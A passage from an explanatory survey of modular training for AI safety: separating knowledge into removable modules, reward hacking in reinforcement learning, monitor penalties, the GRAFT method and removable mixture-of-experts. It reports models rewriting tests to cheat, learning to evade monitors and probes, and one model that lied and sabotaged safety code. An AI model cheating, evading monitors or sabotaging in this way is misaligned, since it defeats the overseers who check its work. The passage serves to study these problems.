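Some knowledge may be impossible to separate by any method. Vaccine designers and weapon designers both need to know how a virus enters a cell. If that knowledge is in the core, it remains after the virology module is removed, and if it is in the module, users without access lose some ordinary biology. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation may not exist when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. A user can also paste a missing fact into the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

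The experiments measure how well a model predicts text, or how much probability it assigns to the right answer. They do not test whether someone could use the model to do harm. Prediction error usually tracks ability on tasks, but it is an average over many words, so a model could predict virology papers poorly overall and still correctly answer the few questions that matter. Shilov and colleagues thought their models were too small for tests of dangerous knowledge to be meaningful. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the 748 billion in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models.

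All these models had also been trained only to predict text. Developers then train a commercial model to follow instructions, answer politely and solve problems, which could change the core and the modules together. Training on thousands of programming tasks, for example, might add cybersecurity skills to the core, even though pretraining had kept them in a module. Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation, and Ghosal and colleagues leave the same question open for NULLs.

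*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), a proposal from November, suggests extending the routing to these later stages. Developers would label each task by the abilities it should require, and they might freeze everything except the cybersecurity module while training the model on cybersecurity tasks. This would require reliable labels for tasks as well as documents, but a single task can draw on several subjects.

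Roland and colleagues also expect that developers may be reluctant to accept the extra complexity of running GRAM in production. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not applied GRAM to any of its production models.

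## Training unwanted behaviour into a module and then deleting it

The modules in GRAM and SGTM hold knowledge from documents, which a developer can label by subject before training. Unwanted behaviour is harder to label in advance, because a model often learns it from its own attempts at a task.

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that usually follows training on text. The model tries each task several times, a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a developer rewards code for passing a set of tests, the model can earn the reward by writing correct code, but it may also be able to earn it by rewriting the tests. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend.

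Current models differ greatly in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in the security company Gray Swan's tests, which covered 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same tests.

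Training a model in one unwanted behaviour can also lead to others. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then also lied about its goals and tried to sabotage code for safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

### Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches

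The obvious remedy is to add a monitor, a program or model that reads each attempt and flags cheating, and to reduce the reward for flagged attempts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple task to show that this can go wrong when the monitor has a blind spot.

A small model answers questions about everyday objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. For questions about colour, a fault in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags answers that contain any of these words except "indeed". For the question "What color is a banana?", the rewards are:

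| Answer | Correctness | Extra word | Total reward | Flagged? | Total after a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to use both "indeed" and "actually". It consistently used "indeed" when there was a penalty, because that now earned more than any other answer in the table. The monitor no longer flagged anything, so a developer who relied on it would think the problem was solved.

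Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail like this, so their results don't show how common the problem is. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tried more realistic monitors in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. One monitor was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, and the other was a much larger language model that judged the code. In most runs, the model was cheating by the end of training despite the penalties.

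The model had learned to get past both monitors. With the judge in place, it added an explanation after the code in 29% of its cheating answers, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor, and the judge was slightly less accurate on such answers. With the probe, the model first settled on cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Later its activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training.

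Monitors that made random mistakes did better. Wong and colleagues simulated these by taking the correct labels and flipping 10% or 30% of them at random. The simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. The reward was 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that ran. If the monitor catches nine hacks in ten and each of those loses the 3 points, the average reward for cheating is

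0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Honest attempts earned an average reward of about 1.25, even though only about a third succeeded, so cheating gave no advantage. A real monitor with the same accuracy may miss one kind of hack every time, and a model that finds that hack earns the full 3.5.

Penalties can still work if the monitor is good enough. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, the model wrote biographies and cheated by inventing facts. A simple judge did not reduce this, but a more capable judge with a stricter threshold stopped it when the problems were also made easier. Similar efforts to improve the probe hardly helped on that task.

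### How GRAFT uses a monitor

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published their own method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), which applies gradient routing to behaviour. It leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update from each attempt.

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two equally small groups of neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter, to every MLP block. For an input x, the output of the enlarged block is

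MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter and g_F the forget adapter. Both contribute nothing at first. In the 8-billion-weight model that Ward and colleagues tested, each has about 28 million weights.

During training, the model attempts tasks with both adapters on. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, both adapters learn from it. If the monitor flags it, only the forget adapter learns, and its update is doubled to make up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would reinforce flagged behaviour less than other behaviour, and the monitor would again act as a kind of penalty.

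Suppose the four banana answers are one group of attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares each reward with an average for the group, and GRAFT uses the average of the unflagged answers, here (1.0 + 1.1) ÷ 2 = 1.05. "Actually yellow" is 0.05 above this average, so training makes it more likely, and "actually green" is 0.95 below it, so training makes it less likely. These two answers change only the forget adapter. The plain answer, 0.05 below the average, and "indeed yellow", 0.05 above it, change both adapters.

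These rules don't prevent the retain adapter from learning to write "indeed", so GRAFT relies on the forget adapter learning most of that habit.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter and releases the model with only the retain adapter, so the retain adapter also has to work on its own. For part of the training, GRAFT therefore switches the forget adapter off and trains only the retain adapter in an anchor environment, which has similar tasks but no opportunity to cheat.

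Ward and colleagues used added neurons because LoRA adapters separated the behaviour less well. Two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix W are both added to it, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could take any values, the same small change to either would have the same effect on the output, so both adapters would learn the same thing from every unflagged attempt. Real LoRA adapters are more restricted than this, but the researchers think a weaker version of the effect remains. Separate groups of neurons can learn different things from the same attempt.

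### A number game with editable tests

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number game called Countdown. For example, given 44, 19 and 35, the model has to reach 98 using each number once, and 44 + 19 + 35 is a correct answer. The model receives a solution file and a test file that checks it, and returns both. It earns the full reward if its solution passes the test it returned.

This lets the model cheat in three ways: it can replace the test with one that always passes, delete the check that each number appears once, or swap in an easier problem and solve that. Ward and colleagues designed the monitor to catch every test that always passes but miss the other two kinds of cheating. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples that included some cheating, which left it cheating on 4.7% of attempts.

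With no intervention, the model replaced the test on most attempts. A penalty stopped this completely, but the model instead deleted the number check on about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only what the monitor caught would have picked a model trained with the penalty from among those trained without GRAFT.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%. On a version of the game where cheating was impossible, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than it had before reinforcement learning, which matched the best of the other methods.

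Deleting an adapter was not enough by itself to stop the cheating. When Ward and colleagues let both adapters learn from every attempt and then deleted one, the model solved about as many problems but still cheated on about 22% of attempts. Training only on the anchor environment's ordinary programming problems caused no cheating but improved the model only slightly at Countdown.

Inoculation prompting is a much simpler method in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then remove this instruction before release. In the Anthropic experiment that The Decoder describes, such prompts greatly reduced the spread from cheating to lying and sabotage. In the main Countdown test, inoculation prompting left more cheating than GRAFT did. It did equally well when only half of the prompts made cheating possible, which may be closer to real training environments.

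### Smaller and larger models

The banana question comes from one of six toy tasks for SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million weights. When flagged answers were penalised or dropped from training, the model still cheated, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. With both adapters on, the GRAFT model used both detected and undetected hacks. After deletion, it cheated less than with any other method and still did better at the tasks than the original model.

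GRAFT needed an anchor step in these tasks. Ward and colleagues found it hard to design suitable anchor environments for such a weak model, so they reused the same questions with the forget adapter off and a penalty for flagged answers. A fifth of the answers in each batch came from this step. GRAFT therefore applied some of the pressure it is designed to avoid, though much less than ordinary penalties do. Without the anchor step, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks and below the original model's in another. The Countdown experiment did about as well without it.

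In the largest test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B without reinforcement learning, using leading models' recorded attempts at multi-step programming tasks. Half of these attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating attempts. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks and prompted it to look for ways to cheat. After GRAFT, it never cheated. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest attempts each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%.

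A model that never cheats when told to is disobeying an instruction, which the researchers acknowledge may be undesirable. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can remove a tendency. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and the model without routing produced more correct solutions than the GRAFT model. The researchers trained only one model with each method, so these smaller differences may be due to chance.

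### Where the undetected cheating goes

GRAFT's main assumption is that undetected misbehaviour collects in the same module as detected misbehaviour. The Countdown experiment has the most impressive result but hardly tests this assumption. The model could already earn the full reward by replacing the test, so training put little pressure on it to find other hacks, and the kinds of cheating the monitor missed never became common during training. Undetected hacks might spread if they earned more than detected ones.

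Some of the toy tasks are a better test, because the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training and deletion still removed them. Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is absorption, in which the forget adapter receives a larger share of each update because it already contains something useful for cheating. The other is that the updates become smaller. If the forget adapter has already made "indeed" very likely, another answer with "indeed" produces only a small update to either adapter.

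The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. In exploratory measurements, the updates did not divide between the adapters as clearly as they had in Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment, which counts against absorption. But GRAFT did better in the 32-billion-weight test than an inoculation adapter, a related method covered in *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*. In Ward and colleagues' version of that method, the forget adapter learns the bad behaviour first and then stays fixed while the retain adapter trains alongside it. If smaller updates were the whole explanation, the fixed adapter should have worked about as well as GRAFT.

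There is also some evidence that the forget adapter learned more than one way to cheat. Ward and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B model trained on Countdown other programming problems in a similar format. With both adapters on, it cheated on about 40% of them, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code, which the Countdown format doesn't allow. The original model cheated on 11.5% and the model without the forget adapter on 9.9%. But when the researchers changed the format further, the forget adapter barely changed how often the model cheated in four of five cases.

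GRAFT failed most clearly on a toy addition task. The task uses the same four extra words as the banana task, but its monitor catches "indeed" and misses the other three. When Ward and colleagues reversed this so that the monitor missed only "indeed", the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time after deletion. They explain that GRAFT still worked under similar reversals in two other tasks because the monitor still caught a substantial share of the cheating.

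That share is hard to judge before training. The reversed monitor is the same one that worked in the banana task, where "indeed" also accounted for about four fifths of the cheating at the start. A developer who saw only the monitor and the untrained model would have had little reason to expect success in one task and failure in the other.

The assumption is also likely to fail if undetected misbehaviour has little in common with the detected kind. For example, a module that has learned to rewrite tests may contain nothing useful for flattering a user, so the retain adapter could learn flattery as easily as the forget adapter. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments had simple, fixed blind spots, and nobody has yet tested GRAFT in that setting with a language model as the judge. If a monitor wrongly flags good attempts, the forget adapter could be the only one to learn useful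 skills, which would be lost when that adapter is deleted.

GRAFT can also fail when cheating replaces honest work. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model earned reward for copying the list unsorted but could not tell when copying would be rewarded. It copied on every prompt, so neither adapter had any sorted lists to learn from. A penalty did slightly better here because it made copying less rewarding.

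### Routing without a monitor

A developer might not need a monitor if the model's own activations distinguished cheating from honest work. An independent researcher tried this in a 2026 forum experiment, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work. The researcher wrote pairs of honest and cheating solutions, ran them through Qwen3-4B and averaged the differences between their activations. This gave a steering vector, a list of numbers that should point from honest work towards cheating. Attempts whose activations matched the vector would update only a removable adapter.

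At first this seemed to work perfectly, but so did a vector made from sentences about vampires and werewolves. To save time, the researcher had started the training by adding ready-made cheating solutions from another source. Almost any vector, even one unrelated to cheating, could distinguish these from the model's own writing.

Once all the attempts came from the model itself, none of the vectors identified cheating reliably enough for routing. The researcher then used the examples only to set the adapters' starting weights, to make one adapter more likely to learn cheating. Deleting that adapter reduced cheating from 53% to about 20%. However, the rate was only slightly higher, at 22%, when the researcher reversed the starting weights, and each test used just 32 prompts. The vector's direction may therefore have contributed very little.

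### Switching off a fine-tuned behaviour

Developers also train behaviour into models deliberately and may later want to switch it off. They often do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on examples of the desired behaviour. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, try to compress the change into a smaller part, which they call a carrier. They write the new weights as

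W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

Here W_base is the original weights, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and M is a mask of ones and zeros that selects which changes to keep. If fine-tuning raised a weight from 2.0 to 2.3, a 1 in the mask keeps it at 2.3 and a 0 returns it to 2.0. Training then adjusts both M and ΔW to keep as few changes as possible without letting the model's error exceed a chosen limit.

To switch the behaviour off without changing any weights, Lin and colleagues put 20 learned lists of numbers in front of the user's text, which the model processes as if they were words. They train the numbers to bring the model's activations and answers back towards those of the original model.

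The simplest behaviour was to answer "I don't know" to everything. Four compressed models still did this at least 97.5% of the time without the learned prompt, and at most 1% of the time with it. The mask removed about three quarters of the change from fine-tuning in three of them, but only 38% in the fourth. Writing in the style of Shakespeare was harder to compress. One model's style score fell from 1.75 to 1.18 out of 5 after compression, and to 0.07 with the prompt. The prompt can also harm other abilities. In another model, it lowered the score on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, from 55.4% to 37.4%.

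*Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* claims, in the abstract in its ICML listing, that the same kind of prompt fails on models with ordinary fine-tuning. The full paper makes a weaker claim. In six comparisons, the prompt always brought the compressed model closer to the original than it brought the ordinary one, but the gap was sometimes small. A prompt trained without information about the carrier's location did about as well, so knowing the location seems to have added little.

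An operator who controls the weights can restore the original model exactly by setting the whole mask to zero, just as removing an adapter would, so they don't need the prompt. The prompt could let an operator switch the behaviour off for one request and leave it on for others. But a behaviour that is easier for an operator to switch off may also be easier for an attacker to switch off, which matters most when the behaviour is a safeguard. Where this is a concern, Lin and colleagues suggest keeping the changes spread out or not releasing compressed models. They also note that the attack requires access to the weights, which already gives an attacker more powerful options.

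### The selective modularity agenda

GRAFT carries out part of *Selective modularity*, a research agenda from spring 2025 by two of the researchers behind gradient routing. The agenda proposed training a model to reward hack, confining that behaviour to one region of the network, and then deleting the region. It aims to impose modular structure only where safety depends on it and to leave the rest of the network to ordinary training.

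The agenda compares a developer to a teacher who can catch only some of the students who cheat. If the teacher punishes them during the midterm exams, the others learn what goes unnoticed. The teacher could instead wait and introduce strict measures at the final exam, before the students can adapt, but would have less influence over how they behave in the meantime. GRAFT involves a similar trade-off, and in the toy tasks it often led to lower task scores than penalties did.

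The agenda's more ambitious goals include a physics assistant that knows nothing about human society, computer security or its own situation. Another is teams of AI agents, each lacking certain abilities, so that a dangerous plan would require them to exchange information that people could monitor. Interpretability might also become easier, since researchers could look for traits such as dishonesty in one small region instead of the whole model.

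All of this depends on separating the abilities in question, and some may be too entangled. The agenda describes a small network trained to compress and reconstruct images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. What it learned was also enough to reconstruct 5 to 9, which suggests that routing could not give a network the first skill without much of the second. The authors accept that useful structure may make models much worse at their tasks, or may turn out not to help with safety.

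They also want safety properties that developers can check before release. Removing knowledge comes close to meeting this standard, because a developer can test the removal by briefly retraining the model. It is harder to check that a tendency to cheat in undetected ways is gone. Ward and colleagues could count the undetected hacks because they had designed the monitor's blind spots themselves, but a developer who uses GRAFT because the monitor is unreliable could not count them.

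## Groups of experts that can be used or left out

GRAM and GRAFT add modules to a network so that developers can remove them later. Mixture-of-experts models already consist mostly of small networks with clear boundaries, called experts, which are obvious candidates for removal. If each expert held knowledge of one subject, an operator could load only the experts a task needs, or leave out those that contain dangerous knowledge. Ordinary training doesn't produce such experts, but several research groups have changed the training so that experts correspond more closely to subjects.

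### How a token reaches its experts

Each mixture-of-experts layer has a router with one row of weights per expert. The router multiplies a token's activations x by each row to give every expert a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only the k experts with the highest probabilities run, and the layer's output is

y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x), added up over the k chosen experts

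where p_i(x) is the probability for expert i and E_i(x) is that expert's output. Some designs rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1, and many include a shared expert that runs for every token.

Suppose a layer has ten experts and runs two of them for each token. The text is "acid dissolves the metal". At "the", the router assigns a probability of 0.40 to expert 1, 0.20 to expert 3, 0.10 to expert 9 and 0.05 to expert 7. The other six share the remaining 0.25 about equally. Experts 1 and 3 run, and the output is 0.40 × E₁(x) + 0.20 × E₃(x).

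In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model and grouped tokens by the experts they used. The groups matched surface features such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. For example, one expert might handle "the" in a chemistry paper, a football report and a contract. Tokens from a single document were scattered across many groups, so almost any task needs most of the experts.

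Training rewards good predictions, which don't require experts to specialise by subject. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that even a fixed, random assignment of tokens to experts works well. The router also assigns each token separately, so nothing encourages tokens from the same document to share experts.

A common training rule even pushes them apart. Without some correction, a router may send everything to a few favourite experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use:

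penalty = n × Σ f_i · P_i

Here n is the number of experts, f_i is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and P_i is its average probability. Suppose there are two experts, each token uses one of them, and a chip calculates the penalty over a single chemistry document. If all the tokens go to one expert with a probability of 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2. If the tokens and probabilities are split evenly, it is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. Training therefore favours splitting the document's tokens between both experts.

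An expert's role can also be hard to describe. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives an example from the research model OLMoE, in which an automatic system labelled one expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming after modal verbs, adverbs and infinitives. The grammatical part of the label was right, but the part about meaning was much too narrow, so the label picked out only about a tenth of the words it should have.

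### One pool of experts per document

Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of California, Berkeley released EMO in May 2026. It restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts. The method relies on documents usually staying on one topic, so developers don't have to label any subjects.

For each document, EMO averages the router's probability for each expert over all the tokens and puts the d experts with the highest averages in the pool. In the ten-expert example, suppose the averages are 0.25 for expert 3, 0.20 for expert 7, 0.15 for expert 9, 0.10 for expert 1 and 0.05 for each of the others. With d = 3, the pool is experts 3, 7 and 9.

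At "the", expert 1 is no longer available. EMO divides the probabilities of the three pool members by their total of 0.35, which gives 0.57 for expert 3, 0.29 for expert 9 and 0.14 for expert 7. Experts 3 and 9 run, and training teaches them to handle "the" in chemistry texts. Over many documents, the experts used for chemistry learn to process whole chemistry texts without the other experts.

The penalty for uneven use would work against this if each chip calculated it for only a few documents. EMO instead counts each expert's use across many chips, and training was unstable without this change. If a chemistry document uses one expert and an equally long football document uses the other, overall use is even and the penalty stays at 1.

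EMO also varies the pool size at random, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose. In a smaller test, a model trained with a fixed pool of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, when it used 32 experts and 33.6 when it used all its experts. A model trained with random pool sizes scored 37.0 with 32 experts and 38.1 with all of its experts.

### How few experts are enough

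The main EMO model has 14 billion weights, of which 1 billion are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one shared expert, and eight are active at a time. Wang and colleagues trained it on a trillion tokens and trained an ordinary mixture of the same design on the same data. With all experts available, the two models scored:

| | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
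| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School-level arithmetic problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The researchers describe this as matching the ordinary model, though EMO was slightly worse on four of the five measures.

The researchers then cut both models down for particular subjects, such as physics or history. They ran sample questions through each model and kept only the experts with the highest average probabilities in each layer. A single prompt that included a few solved examples was enough to choose the experts. EMO's performance fell by about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and by about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. The ordinary mixture's performance fell by about 10 and 15 points in the same two cases.

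These losses are easier to judge on MMLU, where guessing among four answers would score 25. EMO scored 42.8 with all its experts, 41.4 with 32 and 39.9 with 16, so the 16-expert version kept about five sixths of the full model's advantage over guessing. A loss of 15 points would leave the ordinary mixture barely above guessing. In one example, the researchers asked how much longer one friend slept than another. The ordinary mixture, cut down to eight experts per layer, kept repeating "2005", while EMO with eight experts gave the right answer.

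EMO's experts seem to have specialised by subject. Its tokens formed groups that matched topics such as health, news reporting and US politics, and tokens from one document usually fell into the same group. The separation was weak in the early layers and clearer in the later ones. Small sets of experts did poorly on a miscellaneous category of questions, as one would expect if each set covered only some subjects.

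Developers may be able to adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary mixture after its trillion tokens of training and trained it on another 50 billion tokens using document pools. With 16 experts, it scored 35.4 on MMLU, much better than an ordinary mixture but below the 39.9 of the model that used pools throughout.

### Letting people assign the subjects

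Earlier designs gave each expert a subject or source in advance. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) trained one expert for each of eight sources, including medical papers, court opinions, Reddit comments and product reviews. During training, every token in a document went to the expert for that document's source, much as labels determine the modules in GRAM, while the attention layers learned from all eight sources.

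New text may have no domain label, so DEMix estimates which experts suit it. Experts that better predicted the text so far get more weight. For example, if a medical expert and a news expert start with equal weights and gave that text probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, their new weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the model mixes their outputs in those proportions.

Mixing improved the predictions, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. In the largest models tested, average perplexity was 13.8 for an ordinary network, 13.8 for DEMix with only the labelled expert and 13.4 with mixing. Using only the labelled expert made predictions worse for general web pages, one of the two news collections and Reddit, probably because each of these sources covers many subjects, so a document's source may be a poor guide to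 its subject.

Branch-Train-MiX starts with finished models instead. Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta made three copies of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. They used the MLP blocks of these copies and of the original model as four experts, averaged the attention layers, and trained the combined model on all the data for another 80 billion tokens. The average score rose from 40.7 for the original to 47.9, with the largest gains in mathematics and code.

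The joint training blurred the assigned roles. School-level maths problems often went to the code expert and the original Llama model, so removing the "maths" expert would leave much of what handles them in place. Without a penalty for uneven use, the model relied heavily on the maths expert and hardly used the code expert. Joint training also let every expert learn from every data source. Freezing the experts during this stage made almost no difference to the average score in a shorter test, but the attention layers would still be influenced by all the data.

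### How FlexOlmo lets a data owner withdraw

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) lets organisations contribute to a model without handing over their documents or training jointly on the combined data. Each data owner gets a copy of a public model with 7 billion weights, adds a second expert beside the public one in every layer, and trains only the new expert and its row in the router. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same unchanging expert. Without this step, the average score in a test with four experts fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

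To start the new row, the owner converts a sample of its documents into lists of numbers that represent their content and averages them. Training then adjusts the row. A negative number b_i lowers each new expert's score, so that in training the expert takes a token only if

r_i · x + b_i > r_pub · x

where r_i is the new expert's row and r_pub is the public expert's. If the new expert scores 4 and the public one 3, a b_i of −0.5 still lets the new expert win, but a b_i of −1.5 does not. This keeps an expert from claiming text that is only loosely related to its data, which matters later because the owners' experts never compete with one another during training.

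The operator then collects the experts and stacks their rows to form the full router. The final research model combined the public expert with seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The researchers supplied all the data themselves to imitate private collections. The model has 37 billion weights, and four of its eight experts run for each token.

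If the news owner withdraws, the operator deletes the news expert from every layer and its row from every router, and doesn't need to retrain the model. No other weights were trained on the news collection, so the model is the same as if the owner had never contributed. Few methods of removing data are this exact.

One optional step makes withdrawal inexact. To improve the router, Shi and colleagues can tune all its rows together on public documents that resemble the owners' private ones. Each owner's data helps select these documents, so the remaining rows still depend slightly on an owner's data after that owner withdraws. Skipping this step keeps withdrawal exact but lowers the average score on 31 tests from 52.4 to 51.3. The operator could instead repeat the tuning after each withdrawal.

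Shi and colleagues tested withdrawal by removing the news expert. The model became worse at writing news, and its scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed. However, the public model, which had trained on web text without news articles, scored 76.0 on news writing, and the full FlexOlmo model scored 80.7. Losing everything the news owner contributed might therefore lower the news score by only about 5 points. Removing the maths expert would be a more revealing test, since the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full model scored 48.5.

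Keeping the data separate can lower performance even if nobody withdraws. In the test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but used about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, the ordinary mixture was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

Withdrawing an expert removes only one owner's data, so anything about virology in the public text or in another owner's collection stays in the model. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies of the expert that other people have already downloaded, and those copies may reveal some of the training text. When the researchers gave the model the opening words of 10,000 maths documents, it reproduced the continuation almost exactly for 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents. For private or sensitive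 data, the researchers recommend training the expert with methods that formally limit what it can reveal.

### Smaller experts and later training

Each FlexOlmo expert is about as large as the MLP blocks of a 7-billion-weight model, so the system grows quickly as owners join. *FlexMoRE* (2026), from a Danish project, keeps one full-size public expert and replaces most of the others with low-rank versions similar to LoRA adapters. Each still has its own router row, so the operator can remove it as in FlexOlmo. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the best version of FlexMoRE used less than a third of the weights of a comparable model with full-size experts and outperformed it. Experts for reasoning tasks needed to be larger than those for factual knowledge.

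Later training stages are harder to keep separate. In April 2026, Ai2's *Train separately, merge together* described Branch-Adapt-Route (BAR), which extends the approach to instruction following and reinforcement learning. With all the shared layers frozen, as in FlexOlmo, reinforcement learning produced no improvement. Unfreezing the layers that read and write tokens raised the score of an expert for using software tools from 20.3 to 46.4. BAR therefore lets each expert's training change some shared layers, then averages the resulting versions of those layers when it combines the experts.

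This works well for replacing a part. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the combined model's code score by 16.5 points and left scores in other subjects essentially unchanged. BAR averaged 49.1 across all tests, compared with 46.7 for Branch-Train-MiX and 50.5 for retraining the whole model from an earlier stage.

Deleting an expert from BAR no longer removes everything the model learned from that expert's data, because the averaged layers keep part of it. To remove all of it, the operator would have to save each expert's own version of those layers, average the remaining versions again and retrain the router. One of BAR's four new experts is for safety, so someone who can leave out experts could also leave out that one.

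### Whether leaving experts out removes a subject

EMO's results show that a small set of experts is enough to handle a subject, but not that the model loses the subject without that set. If two experts have both learned that water boils at 100 °C, the model can still answer a question about it after one of them is removed. Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could exclude the experts for gambling or adult content from products for children, or restrict access to biomedical ones, but they list this as a future direction and have not tested it.

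It might not work. EMO's random pools contained about 67 experts on average, so virology papers could train many experts besides the 16 or 32 that virology uses most. The attention layers and the shared expert also learn from every document, and they stay in place. Blocking DeepSeek V3's most-used experts did badly damage the targeted skill, but the researchers didn't test other skills.

Gururangan and colleagues tested removal more directly in DEMix, taking one expert at a time out of a small model and comparing the result with a model never trained on that expert's source. Averaged over the eight sources, perplexity on text from the removed source rose from 18.2 to 28.5, compared with 30.6 for the model never trained on it. Removing an expert therefore raised perplexity about 83% as much as leaving out its data. For court opinions, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 20.9, compared with 22.7 for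 the model never trained on them. The researchers warn that the shared layers may still hold some of the removed content, and they didn't retrain the models to see how quickly it came back.

Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move dangerous knowledge into removable experts in finished models with up to about 35 billion weights (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, October 2026). Their method, REX, measures how often each expert handles hazardous text and general text. An expert that handles 30% of the tokens in both is probably general-purpose, but one that handles 12% of hazardous tokens and 4% of general ones is a good candidate for copying. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest difference and weakens the originals.

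During training, hazardous text then updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Additional penalties steer hazardous tokens towards the copies. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a light version of the unlearning method RMU to suppress any remaining hazardous knowledge.

In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so a developer could offer approved users the version that includes them. Deleting the experts alone lowered the MMLU score by 2.9 points, while the whole procedure lowered it by 5.2, from 82.4 to 77.2. Across the models tested, when biology was the target, more than half of the MMLU loss came from biology and health questions.

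In another model, Intern-S2, the final unlearning step lowered the score on hazardous biology more than deleting the special experts did. The model scored 79.4% after the knowledge had been moved. Deleting the special experts lowered this to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at about 78.9%, so the choice of experts mattered. Unlearning lowered the score further, from 64.3% to 29.6%, but later training often reverses unlearning.

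Jin and colleagues tested later training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. With REX, the hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% in Qwen3.5 and from 29.6% to 55.0% in Intern-S2. With RMU alone, the scores returned to 78.3% and 82.0%. REX put the special experts back during this training, so that they could absorb relevant changes, and deleted them again afterwards. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public version and trains it on biology doesn't have those experts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the removal would withstand such an attack.

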